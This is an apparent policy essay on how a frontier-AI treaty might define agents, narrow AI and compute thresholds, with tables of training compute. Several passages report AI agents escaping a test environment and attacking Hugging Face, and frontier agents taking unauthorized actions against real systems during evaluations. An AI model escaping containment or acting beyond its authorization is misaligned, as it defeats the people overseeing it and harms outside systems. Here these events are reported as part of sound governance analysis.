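In June 2026, the office of US Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which covers shopping assistants and similar tools. It defines a "custodial user agent" as a software-based agent that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A large platform is one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The draft doesn't define the word "agent" itself. It uses the statutory definition of artificial intelligence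 that covers spellcheckers, but its definition of a custodial user agent doesn't mention AI, so a short script that reorders a customer's detergent every month might qualify.

Warner introduced the bill, S. 5051, on July 21. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that he cited an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI said the same day that its own agents had carried out the attack after escaping a supposedly isolated test environment. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents took part. The bill's definition would almost certainly exclude these agents, because no user had authorized them to do this. Another bill in Warner's package would require secure testing of advanced models before release. A definition based on permission works for consumer protection, but a treaty on frontier AI has to cover agents that act without permission.

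The EU has not defined AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes this as deliberate, since the AI Act regulates AI systems of every design and its definition of an AI system already allows for "varying levels of autonomy". For agents, as for other products, EU law distinguishes the model's developer from the company that builds a system with it. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

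### The software around the model

This split between model and system causes the main difficulty for any clause on autonomy. A language model only produces text. To make it an agent, a programmer writes a loop:

1. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a command line.
2. The model writes the next command.
3. The software runs the command and shows the model the result.
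4. The two repeat this until the model reports that it has finished.

A basic version takes a few dozen lines of code. In 2023 hobbyists used a program called AutoGPT to run GPT-4 this way, though it often got stuck.

If the treaty covers only models that are agents, a developer can release a very capable model without any tools and describe it as passive. Customers can then add tools and a loop that lets it act on its own within hours. If the treaty covers systems instead, it may include far too much. A widely used 1995 textbook definition, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote, counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it as an agent, and that includes a thermostat. Even a more demanding definition has this problem, since Aguirre himself gives trading bots as an example of strong autonomy.

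The same textbook tradition has a stricter idea of autonomy that would exclude the thermostat. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), many writers follow Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who held that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations and learning. A thermostat only follows its designer's rule. But a trading program that learned its strategy from market data would count as autonomous, so drafters would still need to include generality in the definition.

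One solution is to judge a model by what it could do with the best available tools, regardless of which tools its developer supplies. Aguirre's definition of a passive system does this by requiring that it stay limited "even under modest modification". A treaty could cover any general model that reached, say, eight hours on METR's measure of task length when testers ran it in good agent software. This would cover a capable chatbot and exclude the thermostat. But almost every highly capable general model might pass the test, which would make the autonomy criterion nearly redundant and the definition, in effect, a capability limit.

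Testing for long tasks is also hard. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, asks whether the ability to do them resides in the model or in the software around it. If it depends on the software, testers with poor software could pass a model that a clever customer would turn into a dangerous agent. The survey also finds evidence both for and against the view that reliability declines predictably as tasks get longer, so nobody could safely extend the results of short tests to long tasks. Osogami quotes a proposal by Cohen and others to avoid testing by treating a long-term planning agent as dangerous if its developer used enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities. He notes that training compute is the only specific measure of those resources they suggest.

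Drafters could instead regulate agents where people deploy them, as the Singapore framework does. A hospital would have new duties if it let a model order drugs, but not if it only used the model to answer questions. This approach keeps harmless uses legal, but it would do little for a treaty meant to stop dangerous systems from existing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in testing, not on sale. Inspectors would also have to find out what millions of copies of a model were doing, which is one reason MIRI proposed limiting training instead.

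A third approach is to look at how a model was trained. Developers make good agents largely by reinforcement learning on long tasks that require tools. This takes practice environments, collections of tasks and scoring rules, which an inspector could find in the training code. A clause could cover general-purpose models that a developer trains to act over many steps without supervision. It would not cover the thermostat or a trading program that can only trade.

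This seems the best fit for a treaty on development, because inspectors could apply it before the model was finished. But it would still miss some agents. A model can learn to pursue goals just by imitating human writing, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Someone could also download a model and add the training later, and MIRI's draft leaves the same gap for post-training. The clause would therefore need a capability test as well, to cover both kinds of model.

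### Would anyone want a general AI that doesn't act?

Even if drafters solved these problems, an exemption for general models that are not agents might not be worth much to industry, because customers often want AI to do the work rather than advise them on it. Nannini and colleagues report that companies already deploy agents at scale, and describe agents that process refunds, screen job applicants, write and test code, pay invoices and run advertising campaigns. The share of AI use that depends on agents is hard to measure, since one subscription often includes both a chatbot and an agent. But if that share is large, the exemption would protect a shrinking part of the market, and companies would care far more about how the treaty regulated the coding agents now on sale.

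Aguirre replies that people could get nearly everything they want from controllable tools. He argues that physics doesn't need an AI physicist because human physicists could use better instruments. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost". His scheme also allows some agents. Weak or narrow agents can be regulated quite lightly, and even an agent in RT-3 is legal if its developer can make the required safety case. But the developer of an expert-level general agent would have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence on misalignment suggest that even a leading company is far from being able to do so.

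Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and his co-authors have a more ambitious answer. They want to build a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. Human researchers could use its predictions to choose the experiments likely to teach them most, so science would get much of the benefit of AI without an agent running the laboratory.

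The second use that Bengio and colleagues propose is more relevant to customers who want agents. A Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes. Suppose an agent proposes deleting an old customer database. If the guardrail estimates a 3% chance of serious harm and the company accepts no more than 0.1%, the software blocks the action. Customers would keep their agents, and the treaty could require a guardrail for each one. The third use is research on safer superintelligent AI, which Bengio and colleagues consider particularly dangerous to do with agents.

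Scientist AI was only a research plan in 2025. The plan also has to address the possibility that someone runs the system in a loop, asking it which of ten actions is most likely to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer automatically, and asking again. To prevent the model from acquiring goals of its own, Bengio and colleagues propose to keep its training separate from real-world interaction and to have it make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. Those measures would do less to stop a user from supplying the goals, although Bengio and colleagues would also use a second copy of the system to withhold harmful answers.

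If the plan worked, it would be an argument against limiting compute. Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become both safer and more accurate with more compute, because its training has a single best solution and more computation brings the model closer to it. In current systems, by contrast, they see evidence that more training compute makes deception more likely. MIRI's limit applies equally to both kinds of model. Under Aguirre's scheme, a developer could register a Scientist AI in RT-2 and train it up to his much higher cap, provided that nobody could easily make it act.

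## The case against exempting narrow AI

Most drafters of frontier AI rules try to exempt narrow AI. Many human rights advocates think this is a mistake, because harm depends on how people use a system. They want a treaty to cover all AI, with stricter requirements for riskier uses. Some biosecurity researchers worry instead that a few specialized systems could help someone cause a catastrophe.

### Harm depends on use

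In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after face-recognition software wrongly matched his old driver's license photo to a shop's security footage. He spent about 30 hours in custody. The software did only one thing, so a treaty that exempted narrow AI would not have covered it. The harm came from what the police did with the result. A very similar model, possibly with the same training compute and abilities, can group someone's holiday photos by who is in them, and a mistake there hurts nobody.

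A clause based on use also avoids some problems with other clauses. Nobody has to decide when a transcription model has become an office assistant, developers gain nothing by describing a general model as narrow, and the treaty needs no compute threshold that could go out of date. Such a treaty would be broad, but it would place little burden on makers of harmless products, provided that their duties shrink with the risk.

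### The Council of Europe's convention

One treaty, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Council of Europe, 2024), already takes this approach. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024.

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine that works out from its input how to produce a result, such as a forecast, a text or a decision, that may affect the physical or digital world. The definition comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) contrasts such systems with simpler software that only follows rules people have written. The definition would therefore cover a spellchecker that learned from millions of documents but not one that looks up words in a list.

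Article 3 limits the treaty to activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it covers few spellcheckers. States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state declares whether it will apply the treaty's duties or deal with the risks by "other appropriate measures".

Article 16 sets out the main duties on risk. Each state must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must be "graduated and differentiated", meaning they take account of a system's intended use and of how severe and likely the harm is. They include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Each state decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights, and must consider whether to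 ban or suspend them. According to the explanatory report, a state may limit the risk assessments it requires from companies to certain categories of system, so it could exempt most narrow products from them.

The treaty has large exceptions. It does not cover national defense, and states need not apply it to work that protects their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. If a laboratory tests its unreleased models carefully, this leaves much the same gap as the research exception in the EU's AI Act. The treaty might apply if agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did before they attacked Hugging Face, but by then the dangerous part would already have happened.

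These are reasonable choices for a human rights treaty, and the explanatory report states that the convention does not regulate AI technologies "as such".

### What it requires of an image recognizer

The convention puts duties on states, which carry them out through their own laws. A company with an image recognizer has nothing to file with the Council of Europe. A state's duties depend on how people use the system.

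| Use of the image recognizer | What the convention requires of the state |
|---|---|
| Grouping holiday photos or spotting cracked bottles in a factory | Probably nothing, since neither use is likely to affect anyone's rights |
| Assessing job applicants' video interviews at a private firm | Action on the risks, by whichever route the state has declared |
| Matching faces for the police | Risk management, a way to complain, enough information for people to contest decisions, and safeguards such as human review |
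| Finding targets for an army | Nothing, because defense is outside the treaty |

The treaty covers ordinary police work, though it does not require states to include national security work. Its rights to information and procedural safeguards apply only where a system significantly affects human rights, and each state judges whether it does. Two governments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same face-recognition system and both believe they were complying. Friendly states can tolerate that ambiguity, but the United States and China could not rely on such a text to limit frontier AI, because neither would know exactly what the other had promised.

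### Signed by many, ratified by one

By late October 2026, the EU and twenty states, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, had signed the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Only the EU had ratified it, at a meeting in Moldova on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU will apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's own duties to them, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

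The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, which do not include the EU. It takes effect no sooner than three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more signatories ratified in December, it would not take effect before April 1, 2027.

China has not signed the convention and did not take part in the negotiations. Schwab and colleagues point out that none of the eleven non-member states that took part was from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia. China could now join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every party consents to inviting it.

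### Specialized biological models

Supporters of the biosecurity argument judge a system by what it can do, and they deny that a narrow system is necessarily safe. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas use "advanced AI" for both general-purpose systems with near-human performance on many tasks and narrow systems that outperform people at specific ones. Their example of a narrow system is AlphaFold. They suggest that a narrow system can matter as much as a general one, not that AlphaFold is dangerous. Biosecurity researchers worry more about related models that design new proteins or genomes.

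*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, cites a count of 1,107 biological tools that use AI, in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many of them in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The review explains that the abilities that make such models useful for medicine could also help someone alter a pathogen.

Experiments in 2025 made this concern more concrete. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used a genome model to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and some worked in the laboratory. The model's developers had kept viruses that infect people out of its training data. Researchers led by Microsoft found that protein-design tools could produce versions of known toxins that DNA suppliers' screening software often missed. They worked with the suppliers on an update that caught most of these versions.

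*AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, reports that experts saw continued refinement but no fundamental shift. Large biological models still did poorly on cases unlike their training data, particularly when predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. But the scan also found that purpose-built tools still beat large foundation models on specific tasks, so exempting narrow AI might well leave the most useful tool for an attacker outside the treaty.

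This evidence shows what the tools can do, but much less about how likely an attack is, because an attacker would also need the skill and equipment to make the pathogen and release it. AI agents may lower that barrier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI companies, is concerned about general-purpose agents that can operate specialized tools. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) also stresses that the tools differ in risk, and focuses on those that contribute materially to biological design, engineering or experiment planning.

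### A separate rule for biology

If only some biological tools are dangerous, a treaty could keep its exemption for narrow AI while governments cover those tools with a separate rule. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes one in which access depends on a tool's level of risk, with guidance on how to set those levels, whom to treat as a legitimate user and how to verify users' identities. A university virologist might get access to a powerful design tool after an identity check, while anyone could use a harmless one. Controlling access would also give a tool's operators a basis for monitoring how others use it.

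Managed access stops working once a developer releases a model for download, because nobody can check who uses the copies. A rule could also restrict the most sensitive data on pathogens, which would make dangerous models harder to train, though it would hamper some vaccine research.

President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required reports but banned nothing, set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This was a thousand times lower than the order's general threshold because biological models usually take much less compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a short paper from a research hackathon, compared 18 American and British policies and found that nothing equivalent had replaced the order. Most of the remaining rules apply after a model has produced a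 design, for instance when a customer orders DNA.

A definition based on generality would probably not fill this gap. A protein-design model outputs amino acid sequences, so it would not meet the European Commission's indicative criterion for general-purpose AI, and most such models can do too few kinds of task to qualify.

### The reply from supporters of an exemption

People who want to exempt narrow AI answer that a frontier treaty is mainly about preventing loss of control of AI, and that nobody can lose control of a protein model in that sense. The model returns a sequence and stops. It has no plan for a person to interrupt and cannot copy itself to another computer.

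The evidence supports them on this. Schwab and colleagues cite reports from July 2026 in which the British government's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers described frontier AI agents taking unauthorized actions against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen cases in ten evaluation runs. Hardly anyone runs comparable tests on AI tools that read X-rays, so the lack of similar reports about narrow tools proves little by itself, but it is hard to see how such a tool could take these actions.

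This answers the fear of losing control but not the problem of misuse. Supporters of an exemption argue that other laws address misuse. Williams sued, and in 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed to restrict how its police use face recognition. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons whatever software their makers use. Even the explanatory report to the Council of Europe's AI convention partly supports this argument. It says the AI convention is not meant to create new human rights obligations and lets states rely on existing laws that apply to any technology. Villalobos and Maas, who want a broad treaty, also consider most of the AI convention's obligations redundant.

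Other laws deal with wrongful arrests much better than with pandemics, because a court can compensate a wrongly arrested man after the event. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and national rules on AI often apply late. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so "enforcement waits on harm". Enforcement that begins only after an engineered virus has caused harm could come far too late.

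The last part of the reply is that states will not sign a treaty that covers all AI, and that nobody could verify it if they did. The claim about signing is a political judgment, and the record is mixed. Twenty states, including the United States, and the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but it exempts defense, places few requirements on research and lets each state decide how to treat private companies. Breadth can also attract signatures. Villalobos and Maas fear that the United States and its allies might conclude one treaty on model safety while China led developing countries into another focused on sharing AI's benefits. A single broad treaty could offer something to both groups. Nobody has tested either prediction on a treaty that would seriously limit AI development.

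The claim about verification has better support. Inspectors have a realistic chance of finding the largest data centers, but they could not watch every police force and clinic that uses AI. Under the Council of Europe's convention, which does not require such monitoring, parties set up their own oversight bodies and report on themselves, starting within two years of joining. Villalobos and Maas observe that most framework conventions, which set general duties and leave the details to later protocols, lack strong means of implementation. Treaties on weapons of mass destruction, which cover narrower subjects, tend to have better ones.

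Villalobos and Maas would combine the two. Their treaty would cover AI broadly but set detailed, verifiable duties where states already agree, possibly including a ban on highly advanced systems that are easy to misuse. It would also list further protocols that the parties had to negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. One of these could address biological tools, so the main treaty could exempt narrow AI from its limits on training without neglecting those tools. Leaving rules to later protocols risks delay. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the UN's climate convention, although the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect only four months after its parent convention.

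## Does training compute separate general models from narrow ones?

MIRI's compute limit is meant to exempt most narrow AI automatically, because general models take larger training runs. Compute does separate the two at the extremes. Every model known to have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train is general-purpose, and most narrow models fall far below a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But the two overlap between roughly 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP, where most of the proposed treaty limits lie.

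Some of the largest training runs have produced narrow models. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports that the first two models to exceed 10²³ FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017. Both could only play Go. The next model on that scale, a Google chatbot called Meena, came out in 2020. In 2018, a treaty with a limit of 10²³ FLOP would have covered only the two Go programs.

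### Twenty-two models compared

Some developers publish a model's training compute. For other models, outsiders estimate it from the model's size and data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has a database of more than 3,600 models. It considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, its "likely" estimates to within a factor of 10, and its "speculative" estimates to within a factor of 30.

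Many of the figures below come from Epoch AI, some of them from its spreadsheet *Compute-intensive models*. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, compares biological models with language models. The figure for AlphaFold is derived from Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, which puts Evo 2's compute at about 150 times AlphaFold's.

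Weather and speech models take a rougher calculation. Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips for about four weeks, according to the cloud-computing company Spheron. Each chip can do 2.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At the 50% utilization that MIRI assumes, this gives:

32 × 2.75 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 × 2.4 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10²² FLOP

The same method gives about 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the main training run of Aurora, Microsoft's weather model. OpenAI's Whisper has 1.55 billion parameters and was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. If training made three passes over the audio, and each fiftieth of a second counts as one token, the rule of thumb for language models gives about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, though that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

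| Model | Kind | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest threshold passed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Narrow (speech) | ~3 × 10²¹ | None | Calculation above |
| Aurora | Narrow (weather) | ~7.5 × 10²¹ | None | Calculated from Spheron |
| GraphCast | Narrow (weather) | ~1.1 × 10²² | 10²² | Calculated from Spheron |
| AlphaFold | Narrow (protein shapes) | ~1.5 × 10²² | 10²² | Calculated from Asimov Press |
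| Pythia 12B | General | 2.2 × 10²² | 10²² | Brixi and colleagues |
| ViT-e | Narrow (images) | 1.07 × 10²³ | 10²³ | *Compute-intensive models* |
| AlphaGo Zero | Narrow (Go) | Over 10²³ | 10²³ | Rahman and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 13B | General | 4.4 × 10²³ | 10²³ | Brixi and colleagues |
| xTrimo | Narrow (proteins) | 6.0 × 10²³ | 10²³ | Brixi and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | General | 7.2 × 10²³ | 10²³ | Epoch AI |
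| ESM3 | Narrow (proteins) | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Brixi and colleagues |
| Evo 2 | Narrow (genomes) | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Brixi and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 3.3 to 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | *Compute-intensive models* |
| QwQ-32B | General | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | *Compute-intensive models* |
| gpt-oss-120B | General | ~5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues |
| Cosmos 14B | Narrow (driving and robot video) | ~6.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | *Compute-intensive models* |
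| Movie Gen | Narrow (video) | Just under 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | Epoch AI |
| Veo 3 | Narrow (video) | Probably over 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4 | General | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | *Compute-intensive models* |
| Llama 3.1 405B | General | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | *Compute-intensive models* |
| Grok 3 | General | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | *Compute-intensive models* |
| Grok 4 | General | ~5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |

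The newest frontier models are missing because the leading companies rarely disclose their training compute. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run. The 2026 models are probably larger, since the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Makers of self-driving cars disclose no more than AI companies do, so Cosmos, an NVIDIA model that generates video for developing cars and robots, stands in for their models. Its figure is based on the assumption that it took a fifth of the compute NVIDIA used for the whole Cosmos project.

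Evo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 show why narrow and general models overlap in training compute. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly text. By the rule of thumb, their training compute is within a factor of 1.5 of each other. Only DeepSeek-V3 can write software or explain a contract. This difference in abilities comes from the subject matter of the training data, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

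Counting a narrow model above the threshold as one kind of error, and a general model below it as the other, gives these totals:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Narrow models above it (of 12) | General models below it (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 10 | 0 |
| 10²³ | 8 | 1 |
| 10²⁴ | 5 | 3 |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | 6 |
| 10²⁶ | 0 | 8 |

Every threshold misclassifies at least seven of the 22 models, but the list deliberately includes the largest narrow models, so these counts can't be read as error rates. Compute separates general models from narrow ones better in surveys of all known large models. By March 2024, Rahman and colleagues had found 81 models above 10²³ FLOP, and only seven had not been trained on language or text. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Thirty were language models, some of which also handled images or sound, and the other three were the video generators Sora,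 Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch AI looked for models of that size in biology, audio generation and games and found none. About 9% of the models above each threshold were therefore something other than language models, although the 2024 count of language models includes some built for code or proteins.

Some of these errors matter more than others. A limit of 10²⁴ misses three general models, but this is arguably no loss, because a treaty on frontier AI doesn't need to cover models such as Llama 3 8B, which can run on a good laptop. It is a worse mistake to miss gpt-oss-120B, as a limit of 10²⁵ does. That model is considerably more capable than the original GPT-4, although training it took about a quarter of the compute. A limit of 10²⁴ also catches five narrow models, two biological and three video. That number falls to three if text-to-video generators count as general, as the European Commission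 treats them.

Brixi and colleagues estimate that training ESM3 took only 7% more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while its developer, EvolutionaryScale, gives the figure as 10²⁴. Under MIRI's draft, this difference could decide whether training the model was legal. The developer could work out the exact total from its own records, but a foreign government relying on public information could not.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

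Researchers keep finding better network designs, training methods and data, so the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor F is:

t = ln F ÷ ln r

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year (r = 3), it falls a hundredfold in ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or about 4.2 years. By early 2031, a training run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does today. Under MIRI's thresholds, the smaller run would need no permission. A sixteen-chip cluster, which needs two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP, could complete it in about a week.

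The result depends heavily on the annual rate, r. A hundredfold fall would take 6.6 years at twofold a year, 2.9 years at fivefold, and two years at tenfold.

The threefold figure is a few years old. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, gave it in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk (*Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, 2024). The estimate that MIRI cites also comes from Epoch AI's research, so the two are not independent. As an example, Sevilla said that the programmer Andrej Karpathy had retrained a model equivalent to GPT-2 for about $700. Karpathy guessed that the original had cost around $100,000 in 2019. By that guess, the cost fell about 140-fold in roughly five years, or 2.7-fold a year, but some of the fall came from cheaper computing rather than better algorithms.

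The models in the table allow a rough check. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, did better on many tests and used 4.6 to 6.4 times less training compute. This implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.4 to 2.9 a year. The true rate could be higher, because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model, but the estimate of GPT-4's compute is uncertain by more than a factor of two in either direction.

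According to more recent figures from Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. This decline also reflects cheaper chips and competition between companies, so negotiators shouldn't substitute it for r. But the wide range suggests that progress varies a great deal by capability, and that one average rate is a weak basis for a treaty meant to last decades.

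Where no ban is in force, a fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time, because more and more models exceed it. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP would rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. A reporting rule written for a handful of frontier models would then apply to hundreds, many of them well behind the frontier.

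The training compute of narrow models is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that it has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year for the largest protein language models, such as ESM3, and 2.2-fold for specialized models such as AlphaFold. If the faster rate continued, a successor to Evo 2 could pass 10²⁵ FLOP a little over a year after Evo 2, though a shortage of good biological data may prevent that.

### What the training total leaves out

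Developers can also make a model more capable in ways that add little to its training compute. In distillation, they train a small model on answers written by a larger one. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of worked solutions and trains a model with 10 billion parameters on them. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the totals are:

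training the small model: 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

writing the solutions: 2 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² ≈ 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP

training the large model: 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the treaty counts only the small model's own training, the total is well below 10²³. If it also counts the compute used to write the solutions, the total is about 8.7 × 10²³, just under the threshold for MIRI's ban. If it counts the large model's training as well, as Aguirre proposes, the total exceeds 10²⁵. Such a rule would be hard to apply to a developer who downloaded the solutions from someone else. Outsiders often can't tell whether distillation took place. Rumors that Anthropic had used a larger model to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet persisted until its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied them.

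Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. According to *Compute-intensive models*, DeepSeek used about 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP of extra training to turn V3 into R1, which was far better at mathematics and programming. That added only 13% to V3's 4.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a threshold on total compute would barely distinguish the two models. MIRI's separate limit on post-training would cover R1, because the extra training used six times the 10²³ FLOP allowed. This is a good argument for having such a limit.

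Training compute leaves out computation at run time, which Osogami considers the source of much of agents' reasoning ability. Epoch AI normally estimates undisclosed training compute from test scores, but it does not do this for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because run-time computation may change the relationship between test scores and training compute. For ordinary language models, the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

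Narrow models also benefit from run-time computation. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to generate DNA in short pieces, scored each piece with two other models for how well it fitted a desired pattern, and continued from the best ones. The designs improved steadily as Evo 2 generated more candidates, with no further training. The researchers also encoded short Morse code messages in the predicted pattern of open and closed DNA.

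### The academic dispute

Critics of compute thresholds argue that compute is too loosely related to danger to serve as a legal criterion. Scholefield and colleagues cite AI researcher Sara Hooker's point that scaling laws, the formulas relating compute to performance, are only observed patterns. They may not hold for the next kind of model. Experts also disagree about whether to count only the first large training run or to include post-training and computation at run time.

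Evo 2 supports the critics on danger as well as generality. Its developers trained it without data on viruses that infect people, animals and plants. They found no correlation between its predictions and the measured fitness of proteins from viruses that infect humans, and when they tried to get it to produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. A version trained on the same amount of data, but with those viruses included, would have used the same training compute and been more dangerous.

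Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, the best-known defenders of compute thresholds, accept much of this. They proposed using compute as an "initial filter", and they think officials might have to revise a threshold as often as every couple of months. They favor compute partly because the alternatives are weak. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler consider a model's design hard to quantify, find no objective way to measure the quality of its training data, and think its number of parameters is harder to monitor than compute.

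This is a convincing defense of a threshold that triggers an audit. If the filter wrongly selects Evo 2, its developers lose some time and money and then continue. It is much less convincing for a ban, where the same mistake stops the project. In MIRI's draft, only the 10²² threshold works as a filter. The filter argument also doesn't address models below the threshold, since nobody examines them further.

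### Adding a test of generality

The obvious fix is to cover only models that have both a large training run and a wide range of abilities, as the stricter tier of the EU's AI Act does. With a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, this would exclude all five narrow models in the table that the compute threshold alone catches. Officials would also have far fewer models to classify than under a definition based on generality alone. At 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have had to classify 33 known models by mid-2025, and only the three video generators would have caused much argument.

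Evo 2's classification might also be disputed. Brixi and colleagues write that they emphasized "generalist capabilities over task-specific optimization", and Epoch AI puts the model in its "general-purpose" category of biological AI. Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations, helps to locate genes and generates whole bacterial genomes. Most people would still call a model trained only on DNA narrow, but a government that wanted to stop a rival's genome project could quote the developers' description of the model. The treaty should therefore specify whether performing many tasks within one science is enough to make a model general-purpose.

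A generality test does not slow the drift of the threshold, and it would exempt large biological models that some governments want to control.

### Separate thresholds for each field

Drafters could set a low threshold for biological models and a high one for weather or video models. President Biden's 2023 order set a low threshold of 10²³ for biological sequence models. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded it sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. ESM3 would have exceeded it almost elevenfold and Evo 2 more than twentyfold.

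However, a compute threshold for biological models would be a poor guide to which tools are dangerous. In its 2026 survey of 1,196 biological models, Epoch AI concluded that progress depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute, and that compute might matter even less for the abilities relevant to misuse. About one in five of the models (253) were adapted from an existing model, which usually takes little extra training, and 58 of these were built on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. The most compute-intensive protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the most compute-intensive specialized ones, so a threshold of 10²³ would mostly select the former. NTI's proposal to control access according to each tool's risk fits this evidence better.

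High thresholds for harmless fields are easier to defend. If weather models could use 10²⁶ FLOP without permission, forecasters would know in advance that they could train them, which MIRI's optional carve-outs do not guarantee. Inspectors would still have to check that a supposed weather model was trained on weather data, but this would be fairly simple because training one does not require a trillion words of text. A driving model that takes spoken instructions or a medical model that reads case notes would be harder to check.

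### Regulating the developer instead

Some American proposals are based less on the individual model and more on the company that makes it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, sets thresholds for both. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has additional duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

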